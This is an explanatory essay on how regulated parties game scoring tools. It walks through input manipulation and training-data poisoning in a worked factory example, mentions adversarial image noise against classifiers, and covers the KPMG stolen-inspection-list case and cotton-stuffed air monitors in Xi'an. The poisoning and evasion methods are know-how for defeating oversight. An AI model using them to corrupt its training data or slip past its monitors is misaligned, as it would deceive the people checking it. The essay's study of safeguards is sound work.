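# When Regulated Parties Reach the Scoring Tool and Feed It Data That Corrupts Its Results

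## How a scored party can reach a scoring tool

A scoring tool is a formula, statistical model or AI system that an overseer uses to rank, flag or price other parties. A tax office may use one to choose whom to audit, a health programme to set an insurer's payment, and a bank supervisor to decide how much capital a bank must hold against losses. A scored party is a firm, insurer, bank or person whose treatment depends on the tool's output. If the overseer acts under legal authority, the scored party is also a regulated party. Because the output can affect their finances or get them into trouble, scored parties have a reason to want it changed, and some of them have the means to change it.

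Such tools are no longer rare in the US federal government. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study for the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, found that nearly half of the 142 departments and agencies it covered had experimented with AI, and counted 157 uses. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) cites a survey by Congress's auditors that found over 1,200 current and planned uses two years later. Many of these uses, such as a self-driving mail truck, don't involve scoring anyone. *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) describes some that do, including a tool that picks out disability claims likely to succeed and others that predict insider trading.

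None of these tools measures exactly what the overseer wants to know. A creditor, for example, wants to know whether a borrower will repay, but cannot observe that on the day of the loan. In *The Algorithm Game*, the law professors Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) call the hidden quality the "key characteristic" and the observable things that stand in for it "proxies". The two never match perfectly, and a scored party that wants a better score than it deserves must exploit the difference.

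### The path of one record

A hypothetical inspectorate oversees factories but can visit only some of them. Each factory sends in a yearly return giving its number of accidents and its number of overdue machine checks. A scoring tool adds the two numbers, and inspectors visit any factory whose total is 6 or more.

The process starts when the factory fills in the return. The factory can lie, or it can change how it operates so that a truthful return looks better. For instance, it can have a subcontractor employ the people who do the dangerous jobs, so that their accidents appear on someone else's return. If a sensor takes the measurement instead, the factory can interfere with the sensor.

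Next, the tool computes the score. A factory ordinarily plays no part in this step. To change the calculation, it would have to get into the inspectorate's computers or get help from someone who works there.

The factory can also learn from the next step, the decision whether to visit, even if it changes nothing, because a visit or the lack of one is a clue to the rule. A leaked list of coming visits is more useful, because the factory can tidy up before the inspectors arrive.

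After a visit, the inspector records whether the factory had broken the safety rules. That entry is a label, the recorded right answer that a tool learns to predict, such as whether a claim was fraudulent, whether an email was spam, or what a patient actually cost. The factory can influence the label by hiding a fault during the visit or bribing the inspector. Factories that nobody visits get no label, so the inspectorate may never find out which violators it missed. Engstrom and Ho propose that agencies reserve a random set of cases for officials to decide by hand, which would at least test the tool on cases it did not help select.

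The last step is retraining, which means fitting a deployed tool again on newer data. For a payment formula, the usual word is recalibration. The inspectorate uses the returns and labels of recent years to recalculate how to weigh the two numbers, or where to put the cut-off. The factory influences this step indirectly, because the data include its own returns and the labels it helped to shape. Some tools are never retrained. An overseer may set a formula by hand and leave it unchanged for years, and then no scored party can change the tool by supplying bad data, even if it lies on its own return.

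### What "access" can mean

"Access" to a scoring tool can mean at least four things. A scored party may know the rule, meaning which items count and how much. It may be able to query the tool by submitting cases and seeing the results. It may write the inputs the tool uses to score it. Or it may write some of the data the overseer will later use to fit the tool.

A party can easily have one of these powers without the others. A factory that fills in its own return writes the inputs but may not know where the cut-off is. Someone with a copy of a published formula knows the whole rule and can run the calculation as often as he likes, but can't change the official record. A party that doesn't know the rule can learn about it by querying the tool. Bambauer and Zarsky mention one version of this, called "Carnival Booth", from a 2002 article on defeating the computer system that screened US airline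 passengers. Power over the training data takes the longest to have an effect, because the party must wait for the next retraining, and its records are then diluted by everyone else's.

A scored party can come by these powers along five routes.

| Access route | How it works | What the scored party gains |
|---|---|---|
| Insider | Someone at the overseer or its contractor passes on the rule, a list of targets or a login | Knowledge of the rule or of its results; with a login, perhaps queries and changes to the data |
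| Physical entry | Someone reaches the instrument that takes the measurement | Control of an input |
| Lawful publication | The overseer publishes the formula | Full knowledge of the rule, and unlimited queries on a private copy |
| Inference from outputs | The party compares the cases that drew scrutiny with those that did not | A partial and possibly wrong idea of the rule |
| Supplying the data | Law or contract has the party report on itself | Control of inputs, and of training data if the overseer retrains on the reports |

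The last route is self-reporting, which is probably open to the most parties. If an overseer depends on self-reported data, every scored party can reach the scoring tool through its own reports, and a firewall can't block that route.

### One score, beaten twice

Suppose a factory has had 4 accidents and has 3 overdue machine checks, so its score is 7 and it can expect an inspection. If it reports only 1 overdue check, its score drops to 5 and no inspector comes. This is input manipulation, which means changing the data that the tool scores without changing the tool. The false report helps only this factory, and only this year. Other factories with a score of 7 still get inspected. Anyone who visited the factory and counted the overdue machine checks would discover the lie. That count would be an independent check, which is a measurement of the same quality from data that the scored party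 could not influence.

Now suppose the inspectorate had used data to set its cut-off. In a trial year it visited ten factories regardless of score. Five had broken no rules, and they had scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, an average of 3. The other five had broken rules, and their scores averaged 9. The inspectorate set the cut-off at 6, halfway between the two averages, and it will refit the tool once it has data from new visits.

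The company that owns our bad factory also owns five well-run ones. It has each of the five report a score of 9. Inspectors visit, find nothing wrong, and truthfully record "no violation". If these are the only new records, the rule-abiding group now contains ten factories, five averaging 3 and five at 9, for an average of 6. The cutoff, halfway between 6 and 9, is now 7.5, so the bad factory can send in an honest return, score 7, and avoid inspection.

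This is training-data poisoning, in which a party changes the tool itself by supplying data that the overseer later uses to fit it. The false returns went in through the same form as before, but this time the inspectorate used them to fit the tool. Every factory with a score between 6 and 7.5 now escapes, including those whose owners never heard of the scheme. Every label in the data is correct, and few inspectors would think to investigate a firm for reporting too many accidents.

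However, the scheme worked only because the company supplied half of the records in the rule-abiding group. If the trial year had produced a hundred such records with the same average of 3, the five false returns would have moved the cut-off from 6 to about 6.1, and the factory at 7 would still have been visited. The success of such a scheme therefore depends heavily on how much of the training data one party can write.

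### Gaming, lawful and otherwise

Both tricks are forms of gaming, which means changing what the tool measures without changing the quality that the overseer wants to measure. A factory that lowers its score by doing its overdue machine checks is not gaming the tool. In Bambauer and Zarsky's example, a man whose insurer tracks his step count is gaming if he straps the counter to his dog and watches television, but not if he takes up exercise.

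They use "gaming" neutrally, and the term includes many legal acts. Taking a crash course for a university entrance test is gaming if it raises the mark but leaves the student no better prepared. They sort the moves into four kinds. Avoidance keeps a party out of the tool's range, as when a smuggler takes a road without checkpoints. Altered conduct changes behaviour so that a correctly reported input looks better. Altered input falsifies the report. Their example is Volkswagen, a regulated party whose software misreported emissions during vehicle inspections. Obfuscation floods the system with misleading data, which spoils the results for others too. When a rumour spread that police were using Facebook to identify protesters at Standing Rock, more than a million people elsewhere checked in there.

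Bambauer and Zarsky admit that the line between altered conduct and altered input is not sharp. For the overseer, the distinction matters mostly afterwards, when someone has to decide whether the party broke the law. Filing a false return is usually an offence, but filing a true return after cleverly rearranging one's affairs often is not, even though the tool's output may be just as wrong.

### The threat as the 2020 report states it

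Engstrom and colleagues' two-page chapter on gaming begins with parties that learn which variables or cut-offs an agency relies on and adjust them. It then covers adversarial machine learning, the use of machine learning to fool a model. In the extreme form, they write, regulated parties may even reach the tool directly and "feed it new data to corrupt its outputs".

The claim is a single sentence with no example of an incident. It is also unclear which attack the sentence refers to, since new data can corrupt an output directly or through retraining. An endnote cites two sources, but neither leads to a case of a regulated firm doing this.

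Bambauer and Zarsky include falsified inputs among their four kinds of gaming, but their article has little beyond two footnotes on corrupting what a tool learns. In one, they note that attempts to game a learning system might compromise the learning, and that computer scientists design against this, partly by randomising the process. In the other, they describe a thought experiment by Ryan Calo and colleagues about a crowd-sourced credit rating. The attackers set up a web page on which people mark skateboarders as ideal borrowers, then post skateboarding photographs of themselves and get a loan on comfortable terms. Bambauer and Zarsky add that the example is "somewhat limited to the crowd-sourcing context". In a third footnote, they give a fictional example of someone rewriting the test itself, in which Captain Kirk of *Star Trek* reprograms a simulator at the academy.

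The second citation is to page 256 of Julie Cohen's *Configuring the Networked Self* (2012), a book on copyright, privacy and the design of networks. Bambauer and Zarsky quote the same page's remark that automated systems rely on algorithms that "align and systematize the meanings of data about people and events". They use it to argue that gaming leaves people some room to play, which is a point about personal autonomy, not about a firm tampering with a regulator's software.

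The sentence is a conjecture by people who had looked closely at how agencies use these tools. The worked example above shows that what it describes is logically possible, but the sentence provides no evidence about how often this happens, or whether it had happened at all by 2020.

### The patent office

The report's fullest illustration of gaming concerns the US Patent and Trademark Office, which uses AI tools to sort applications by subject and to search for earlier inventions. The sorting decides which unit examines an application, and some units grant more patents than others. Engstrom and colleagues say applicants have long adjusted their wording to steer applications towards lenient units. They suggest that machine learning creates more opportunities for gaming, because an applicant could add to an application's images the kind of visual noise that has led good image classifiers to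 misread pictures.

They describe steering by wording as an established habit, and raise noise as a possibility without naming any applicant. Both are input manipulation. Because the applicant writes the application, he needs no special access to the inputs, only some idea of how the sorting works.

A patent applicant might be able to buy an idea of how the patent office's classification tool works. The company that supplied the tool also sold services to applicants, and advertised its work for the office as an asset. An endnote by Engstrom and colleagues cites the website of Serco, a large government contractor. They don't allege a leak, but they worry about the incentive for one. They consider this a serious concern because contractors were responsible for roughly 30% of the federal AI uses they counted.

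Their main worry about gaming is that it favors large firms. A large firm can employ computer scientists to reverse-engineer an enforcement tool and avoid being flagged, for example by wording its filings to evade the securities regulator's text-reading tools. A small firm without those resources ends up with more than its share of inspections. They also warn that the tools could lose political support if the public comes to see them as rigged.

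The worry is plausible for any attack that depends on working out a hidden rule, but it may not hold for all other attacks. Bambauer and Zarsky broadly agree that wealth and education help, but they point out an exception in online reviews. As with the five false returns, a handful of fake reviews can swamp the few genuine ones that a small new business has, whereas fake reviews of a large old firm have to outweigh a long record.

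### The proposed safeguards

Engstrom and colleagues list several ways to make a tool harder to game. An agency can make the model more complex; with forty items on the return instead of two, a factory would struggle to tell which one to change. It can reconfigure the model periodically, so that what a party learned last year becomes outdated, or add randomness, so that the same return does not always get the same result. It can rely on traits that parties cannot readily change, such as a person's education or postcode, or the age of a factory building. Its programmers can also use adversarial training, in which they train the tool against a second model built to fool it, so that it learns from its failures.

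They acknowledge that these measures risk making a tool harder to interpret for the parties it scores, and even more so for the average citizen, which reduces transparency and accountability. How far secrecy justifies these losses is disputed. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that people can game a tool only in a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure.

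The remaining safeguard is punishment, which the patent office already uses against parties who breach their duties of disclosure, candour and good faith. Sanctions work only if the agency can detect breaches, and Engstrom and colleagues expect detection to be expensive and difficult. They don't consider any of these reforms a complete solution. They think an agency should sometimes tolerate gaming for the sake of a more open and effective tool, and sometimes should not build a tool at all.

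Bambauer and Zarsky, whom Engstrom and colleagues cite for several of these measures, also suggest gathering more data on the same proxies, from different sources, or collecting the data again. The chapter leaves out this measure, as well as keeping outsiders away from the tool. In the next chapter, on contractors, Engstrom and colleagues note that an agency that builds its own tools leaks less about how they work.

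### Simple formulas and private overseers

Much of the available evidence on tampering comes from settings that are quite unlike an agency's machine-learning system. Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays private insurers by a public formula, and email providers filter spam without legal authority over its senders. This evidence is still relevant because records in these settings go through much the same steps, from submission to score to decision, and the insurer or sender can act at many of the same points.

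Simple scoring tools can be gamed too. Bambauer and Zarsky treat as an algorithm the guidance that told US highway police which signs suggest a drug courier: a single key on the ring, fast-food bags, an air freshener. A smuggler who learns the list can add keys and clean the car. In their view, machines differ from police officers mainly in being more rigid and consistent, which makes them easier to game systematically. A published formula also provides better evidence of gaming, because outsiders can calculate how much each changed input affected the score.

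Evidence from private overseers, such as the operators of spam filters, calls for more caution. A spammer whom the filter catches loses a message and sends another, whereas a firm that lies to its regulator risks a fine, its licence or a prosecution, and may well decide against it. Spam can therefore show that an attack works and how much bad data it takes, but it is a poor guide to how many regulated firms would try.

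## KPMG and the stolen audit inspection lists

Companies listed on US stock markets must have an accounting firm audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, inspects the auditors. Each year its inspectors pick some of a large firm's audits and read the workpapers, where the audit team records what it tested and found. If the workpapers lack enough evidence to support the team's opinion, the inspectors record a deficiency. The share of inspected audits with deficiencies works as a score for the firm.

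KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, had a poor and worsening inspection score. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected for 2013, or 46%, up from 34% the year before. The main account of what KPMG did next is *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB. KPMG admitted the facts in the order.

The PCAOB kept secret which audits it would inspect until it notified the firm, and it never disclosed how it chose them. The SEC describes the method only as "confidential internal analyses" using quantitative and qualitative criteria. The SEC did not show that machine learning was involved, and the process may have been closer to a checklist combined with expert judgement. How the regulator drew up the list makes little difference to a firm that obtains it.

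### Hiring the inspectors

KPMG got the list through insiders. In spring 2015 it hired Brian Sweet, a PCAOB official on the team that inspected KPMG. The new job paid $525,000, more than double his old salary, according to *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*, an account by the watchdog group POGO that draws on the later trial. Sweet left the PCAOB with a hard drive holding the list of KPMG audits the regulator would inspect that year, the focus of each inspection, and all the criteria for choosing the audits.

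Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran KPMG's national office, told him on his second day to remember where his paycheck came from. Middendorf testified that he had asked only for what Sweet was allowed to share. Sweet's superior, Thomas Whittle, got the list and forwarded it to Middendorf within the week.

In 2015 the list was of limited use because KPMG had already locked the files of all but two of the audits on it. The SEC found no sign that anyone changed any workpapers. Instead, Sweet told some of the partners in charge why the PCAOB had picked their audits, so that they could prepare their answers. KPMG's national office believed that good answers made inspectors less likely to find a deficiency.

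The criteria remained useful because KPMG had hired a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would select in 2016. Sweet recalled that Middendorf and Whittle told him to share everything he knew. In September he reported that he had spent "quite a bit of time" trying to guide the consultant's modelling. The SEC gives no figures for the model's accuracy, and in 2016 the firm relied on another stolen list.

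Sweet also kept in touch with colleagues who wanted to follow him. One was Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader, who sent him a confidential document while hoping for a job at KPMG. According to his testimony, as POGO reports it, she also called him during an inspection of a KPMG audit to ask whether to write up a possible problem. He advised against it, and she agreed. He said that another inspector sent him a résumé and then went easy on KPMG. If his account is true, the prospect of a job corrupted the inspection findings themselves. In the terms used for the hypothetical factories, the insiders were changing the labels, which they could do without a list.

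There were many potential insiders. Using LinkedIn profiles in November 2019, POGO counted more than 340 PCAOB employees who had worked for one of the four largest firms, out of a budgeted staff of 838. More than 160 people had moved from the PCAOB to one of those firms. Such moves are legal, and a regulator of auditors needs people who understand auditing. KPMG later told POGO that it no longer recruits directly from its regulators or directly hires anyone who has worked on KPMG matters at a regulator.

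Whittle testified that he had warned Sweet his value would fall over time, as the PCAOB changed its staff and found new concerns. This gives some support to periodic reconfiguration, one of the safeguards that Engstrom and colleagues list, but reconfiguration does little good if the firm can get a fresh copy.

### Thirteen names by telephone

In early March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB inspections leader, learned that he had missed a promotion. On March 28 he called Holder, by then at KPMG, and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. Sweet testified that Wada had found the names by opening the KPMG team's schedule in the PCAOB's internal system. Wada was then assigned to inspect a different audit firm, so a system that showed each schedule only to the team using it would have stopped him.

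The call came after KPMG had issued its reports on all 13 clients but before it had locked the audit files. An audit team must finish its testing before it issues its report, but the standards at the time gave it up to 45 days afterwards to assemble the final file. KPMG locked its files only at the end of that period.

Seven of the 13 were banks in a KPMG programme that monitored audits of loan-loss allowances. An allowance is the amount a bank sets aside for loans it expects borrowers not to repay. It depends heavily on judgement, and inspectors had repeatedly criticised KPMG's work on it. Middendorf, Whittle and David Britt, a co-leader of the banking group, agreed that Sweet and others should review the seven files again before the files were locked.

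A review of only those seven banks would have looked odd, so they needed a cover story. On the day of the call, Britt emailed the partners in charge of all 35 banks in the programme and told them that the national office needed more information from the workpapers to finish its monitoring. Over the next few weeks, the reviewers proposed revisions to the seven files, and the audit teams decided which ones to make.

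KPMG manipulated the input to the PCAOB's inspections by changing the files that inspectors would grade. It did not change which audits the PCAOB selected. An edit made in April could improve an audit's record, but it could not supply evidence that the team had lacked when it signed its report.

Sweet testified that one review uncovered deficiencies so serious that KPMG changed the conclusion of the audit. The correction may well have left the company's investors better off, but by flagging the problems itself, KPMG also deterred the PCAOB from conducting an inspection that would probably have gone badly for the firm.

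### The replacement sample

Unlike in earlier years, the 2016 inspections produced no comments on KPMG's auditing of general loan-loss allowances. The PCAOB marked two of the bank audits that Sweet had reviewed as "positive quality events", meaning audits so good that it wanted to find out why. In a presentation prepared for the PCAOB, KPMG called the results "terrific" and credited its own internal quality control. Whittle testified that he was pleased but also worried that, without the same information the next year, the deficiencies might return and be hard to explain.

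Nobody could tell from the score alone whether the monitoring programme had worked or the firm had cheated. After KPMG reported the leak in 2017, the PCAOB inspected KPMG's audits of ten more banks for the 2016 cycle, to replace the ones the firm had known about in advance. Six of those audits had deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances.

The replacement sample was an independent check because KPMG did not know which ten audits it would contain while it could still edit the files. KPMG's own policy should have locked those files months before the PCAOB chose the audits. The ten audits came from the same firm and inspection cycle as the first group and covered the same kind of client. If KPMG had really learned to audit loan-loss allowances, inspectors should have found about as few problems in these audits as in the first group.

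Luck is a poor explanation for the difference. Suppose the PCAOB inspected all seven reviewed banks and found no fault with their allowances, so that six of the 17 audits were deficient. If deficiencies fell at random, the chance that all six would be among the ten replacements is about 1 in 59.

The size of the effect is much less certain. Six deficient audits out of ten is compatible with a true deficiency rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The PCAOB also did not choose the two groups at random. If it had picked the riskiest banks first, the replacements were easier audits and the comparison understates the effect of the editing. The comparison overstates the effect if inspectors who knew about the cheating read the new files more severely. The SEC also describes the two results slightly differently, reporting no comments on the "general" allowance in one case and deficiencies in auditing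 the allowance in the other.

It is impossible to calculate how much the scheme improved KPMG's overall score because the PCAOB did not publish the original 2016 results. According to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *KPMG Under Scrutiny; Ernst & Young Forms Oversight Panel* (2019), the PCAOB eventually reported that 22 of 51 audits were deficient for 2016 and 26 of 52 for 2017. The 2016 figure presumably includes the replacements.

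A replacement sample also cannot correct for lenient inspectors, who would be just as lenient with the new files. In the 2025 inspections, the deficiency rate of the four largest firms fell to 8%, from 20% a year earlier, and KPMG's was 13%. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) puts the odds of so large a drop by chance at 1 in 14,000. Its author does not allege a leak but suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC has become more lenient with the firms, and concedes that this is speculation. Testing that suspicion would require someone other than the PCAOB to grade the files.

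### How the scheme came out

Wada gave Holder more information in 2017, starting with a preliminary list in January. In early February he gave her a list of 47 stock ticker symbols, which she understood to be the final selection for the year. He also supplied the focus areas for the banks and the PCAOB's list of KPMG partners with poor evaluations. This time the audits were still under way, so KPMG could change the work itself as well as the record of it. When Sweet wondered what to do with the list, Middendorf replied that it was "too good not to use".

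Sweet then began to warn the partners in charge of the listed audits. One of them suspected that the firm had obtained confidential information, and her concerns reached KPMG's management, which reported the matter to the PCAOB. This was nearly two years after Sweet had arrived with his hard drive. The PCAOB's checks had not exposed the scheme, and its inspectors had cited two of the doctored files as models.

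The SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019) announced that KPMG had agreed to pay $50 million, a penalty that also covered cheating on the firm's internal training exams. Most of the cheating was sharing answers, but some auditors changed the scoring tool itself, which KPMG did not do in the case of the PCAOB's inspections. The web link to each exam contained the pass mark, in a form such as "MasteryScore=70", and auditors could change the mark by editing the number. Twenty-eight auditors did this four or more times, and some who did it passed with less than 25% of their answers right.

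KPMG also began requiring teams to lock electronic workpapers within two business days of issuing a report, although the standards still allowed 45 days. The firm's history suggests that locking files sooner would help. In 2015 it had the full list but almost no open files, and it changed nothing. In 2016 it had only 13 names, but the files were open, and it revised the workpapers for seven banks.

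Locking the audit files quickly would not have been enough in 2017, because KPMG got the names before the audits were finished. A firm with early notice can put its best people on the chosen audits, and Middendorf and Whittle assigned extra staff to two audits on the January list. This might improve those audits and benefit the two clients, but the inspected sample would no longer represent the rest of the firm's work. To prevent this, the regulator would have to choose the audits after the files lock, or at least keep its choices secret until then.

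### What became of the convictions

Sweet, Holder, Whittle and Britt pleaded guilty. Middendorf and Wada went to trial, and in March 2019 a jury convicted them of wire fraud but acquitted them of conspiring to defraud the SEC. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months. Both stayed free on bail while they appealed.

Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain money or property. The trial judge had accepted the inspection lists as property because the PCAOB had spent time and resources making them. That reasoning no longer held after *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In that case, an employee of the agency that runs Medicare had leaked planned payment rates, and hedge funds had traded on them. The court held, over a dissent, that the plans were not the agency's property. A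 publisher's confidential information can be property because the publisher sells it, but a regulator sells nothing and can still carry out, change or drop its plan after a leak.

In a Second Circuit *Motion Information Statement* of July 2023, prosecutors conceded that the lists had value only in the exercise of regulatory power and asked to dismiss the charges against Middendorf and Wada. The court agreed that December, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. In *United States v. Middendorf* (2024), the trial court vacated Britt's conviction for the same reason. Holder's was vacated in March 2024, after she had served eight months in prison, and by then Sweet and Whittle had also been cleared, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had also admitted conspiring to defraud the SEC, a charge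 that *Blaszczak* did not affect. The judge vacated that conviction too, so that she would not be worse off than her acquitted co-defendants. None of the six people still has a conviction from the scheme.

Federal fraud law therefore offers little protection for a regulator's selection data in the Second Circuit. The same reasoning would probably cover the weights of a scoring model that an agency builds for its own use. A contractor that sells such a model might have a better claim, because the model is its merchandise. Prosecutors can still charge a conspiracy to defraud the government, but the KPMG jury rejected that charge. The Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Applies Supreme Court Decision* (2023) notes that Congress could write a broader law.

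Professional discipline doesn't depend on whether the lists were property. In July 2021 the SEC sanctioned Whittle (*In the Matter of Thomas Whittle, CPA*, 2021) and Britt (*In the Matter of David Britt, CPA*, 2021). It found that Britt had broken a PCAOB rule requiring integrity and had helped Sweet breach the PCAOB's ethics code on confidential information. The SEC could sanction them because it controls which accountants may practise before it. An overseer without similar power over the people it scores would have to rely more on keeping its data safe.

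### Predicting the list from public data

Even if no one leaks the PCAOB's inspection list, outsiders may be able to guess part of it. *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, an academic study, used public records of the PCAOB's searches of company filings to infer which audits interested it. George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB’s curtain* (2025) summarises how the researchers checked this method. For audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every three years, searches rose by 61% to 132% in inspection years. Using transcripts from the Middendorf trial, the researchers also found that searches spiked for a list of KPMG audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2016.

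They then used only public data to build a model that predicts which of the four largest firms' clients will have their audits inspected, and its predictions closely matched the actual inspections. The PCAOB appeared to respond strongly to conspicuous events such as a bankruptcy, a restatement of accounts or the departure of a chief financial officer. An audit firm could lawfully build a similar model, though even a good forecast is less useful than a list of the clients selected. Most of these events are also hard for an auditor to hide.

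Random selection limits how well a firm can forecast which audits will be inspected. In its report on KPMG's 2025 inspection, the PCAOB (2026) states that it uses both risk-based and random methods, and that it bases most selections at least partly on its own evaluation. Random selection would not have stopped Wada, however, because he could have read out a randomly chosen name as easily as any other.

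## Tampering with air quality monitors in China

Local environmental officials in China police the polluters in their area, but they are also scored themselves. The national clean air plan for 2013 to 2017 set targets for cutting the pollution measured by air monitors. It called for a 10% nationwide cut in PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across (Development Asia, 2022), and cuts of 15% to 25% in the finer PM2.5 particles in three heavily populated regions. The central government divided the work among the provinces and cities, and the readings counted in officials' performance reviews.

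China's environment ministry directly controls more than 1,300 monitoring stations. In early 2016 officials in Xi'an, a large city in the northwest, used a key to get into one of them and stuffed cotton into the equipment. They did this without informants inside the regulator, which KPMG had needed.

### A key, a password and some cotton

The station was in Xi'an's Chang'an district, and the ministry had already tried to keep local officials out of it. According to *Guiding Case No. 104*, a summary of the judgment published by the environmental law portal InforMEA, the equipment sent hourly readings to the national monitoring centre, which published them live. A company from Wuhan, in another province, maintained the station under contract to the ministry, and nobody else could enter without permission.

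On February 4, 2016, the station moved to the roof of a university building. Caixin's *Seven Imprisoned for Stuffing Cotton Into Air Pollution Monitors to Skew Readings* (2017) reported that the district's officials secretly copied the key while helping with the move. Li Sen, who ran the district's monitoring unit, also memorised the password to the monitors.

The station draws in air through a sampler and measures the particles in it. Cotton in the sampler catches some of the particles first, so the instrument measures air that is cleaner than the air outside. Caixin's *Court Papers Reveal How Officials Faked Xi’an Air Pollution Readings* (2018) counts 28 acts of tampering in February and early March. On the morning of March 6, for example, Li noticed a high PM10 reading, called an employee to his office and gave him cotton padding. Investigators later found ten cotton masks in that office,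 five of them cut into pieces.

Li's superior, He Limin, headed the district's environmental protection bureau. Li testified that He Limin had pressed him to do something about the pollution readings as early as April 2015. Li said he had replied with a photograph of a sampler and an explanation of how to tamper with it. He Limin told the court that he was under "immense pressure" because of the performance reviews.

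Caixin's 2017 report adds that the officials used the password to alter data on computers connected to the ministry's servers. InforMEA's summary doesn't mention this, and in that summary the court relied only on the blocked samplers.

### From the sampler to the city ranking

The ministry used the station's readings to rank 74 cities for February, March and the first quarter of 2016. It published the rankings and reported them to the State Council, China's cabinet. As far as the court record shows, the ministry calculated everything correctly.

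A rough example shows why that did not help. Xi'an had 13 national stations, and a city's result is the average across its stations. At 10 p.m. on March 5, the Chang'an station reported 213 micrograms of PM10 per cubic metre, while nearby stations averaged 361. If the other 12 stations were all at 361, and the true figure at Chang'an had risen in step with its neighbours to about 412, the city's average should have been 365. The false reading reduced it to 350, about 4% too low. Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed the error, because the calculation was correct. This is input manipulation, and it did not change other cities' scores.

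The effect on the quarterly ranking was probably small. The court listed about 150 hours of abnormal PM10 readings, or 7% of the quarter, so this one station can hardly have moved Xi'an's quarterly average by even 1%. A change that small would affect the city's rank only if another city's average was very close. The district's officials may have had more to gain if their reviews depended on their own station's readings.

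### How the monitoring centre noticed

During an audit on March 5, the national centre saw that the station's figures were unusually low. The court compared its PM10 readings with those of nearby stations:

| Time | Chang'an station | Average of nearby stations |
|---|---|---|
| March 5, 7 p.m. to 10 p.m. | fell from 361 to 213 | rose from 316 to 361 |
| March 6, 4 p.m. to 5 p.m. | rose from 188 to 426 | fell from 318 to 310 |
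| March 6, 5 p.m. to 7 p.m. | fell from 426 to 309 | fell from 310 to 304 |

The jump in the station's readings on the afternoon of March 6 presumably came when someone removed the cotton. Two hours later, its readings nearly matched those from neighbouring stations again.

The same tampering took place in a second Xi'an district, Yanliang. On February 22, Zhang Feng, who was in charge of the district's stations, carried two sampling devices to a spot that the security cameras did not cover and put cotton balls in them. At 1 p.m. on February 24, Yanliang's station reported about 15 micrograms of PM2.5, while other sites in the district showed more than four times as much. At Chang'an, two of Li's subordinates went back on March 7 and 9 to delete the security camera footage.

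The Chang'an station already had an outside operator, direct data transfer and cameras, but the tampering still went on for a month. Readings from the other stations exposed it. Those stations were an independent check, like the ten replacement audits in the KPMG case, because Li could not change their readings and the same smog covered all of them.

Comparing nearby stations works best for catching large or careless tampering. Readings from two stations a few kilometres apart rarely match exactly even without tampering, so an official who lowered every reading by 5% might never be noticed. The comparison would also fail if every station in a city had cotton in it. The known cases are therefore likely to be the crude ones, and they are poor evidence of how many officials cheated more carefully.

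### The verdict

In June 2017 a Xi'an court sent seven people to prison. Li got 22 months, and three subordinates got 15 or 16. The court record lists 19 months for He Limin, although Caixin reported 17. In the Yanliang case, Zhang Feng got 19 months and Tang Shixing, the head of the district's bureau, got 17.

The court treated putting cotton in the sampler's pipe as the crime of disrupting a computer information system. It reasoned that the sampler was an integral part of a system that processed data automatically, so blocking it made the system malfunction. China's Supreme People's Court endorsed this reading in December 2018 by making the judgment a guiding case for other courts, as it announced in *SPC releases guiding cases on cyber crimes* (2018).

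The Chinese law article *Criminal Law Qualitative Analysis of Interference Sampling Behavior in Environmental Monitoring* argues that the court confused the system's purpose, which the tampering defeated, with its operation, which continued normally. This description of what happened seems right, because the computers received, stored and averaged the number as they should. The Chinese courts stretched the offence to cover the tampering, whereas American judges declined to stretch wire fraud in the KPMG case.

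### What automation removed

The Xi'an officials resorted to cotton because automatic monitoring had made it harder to simply report false figures. Until the early 2010s, the ministry relied on pollution figures that local governments reported. It then switched cities to automatic monitoring in three waves, in 2012, 2013 and 2014.

In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) used the switch to automatic monitoring to estimate how far the earlier reports had understated pollution. Their method, called regression discontinuity, compares the figures just before and just after a cut-off date, in this case the day a city's monitoring became automatic. There is no reason for real pollution to jump on that particular day, so a jump in the reported figures should come from the change in reporting. Because cities switched on different days, a single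 spell of bad weather could not explain a jump in all of them.

Across 654 such comparisons, reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately and stayed higher. If the automatic readings were right, the earlier reports had shown only about 74% of the true level. Online searches for face masks and air filters also rose, which suggests that people had been buying too little protection because they thought the air was cleaner than it was.

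The jump does not show how much of the understatement was deliberate. The new instruments may have read higher than the old ones, or officials may have made honest measurement mistakes. But random mistakes would have pushed some figures up and others down, and officials had an obvious reason to prefer low figures.

### What automation left open

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) write in *Effects of Automated Monitoring on Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets* that automation left local governments with "virtually no ability to manipulate data directly". Xi'an is a counterexample, since its officials tampered with a station that was already automated. The study is mainly about a subtler response, in which local governments cleaned the air around the monitors and neglected the rest of the city.

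One study used satellite estimates of PM2.5 from 2008 to 2017, which cover all of China, including places without a monitor. Before monitoring was automated, pollution near the monitors and farther away had followed similar trends. Afterwards, pollution was 3.2% lower within three kilometres of a monitor than in unmonitored areas. The effect on whole cities was too small to distinguish from zero.

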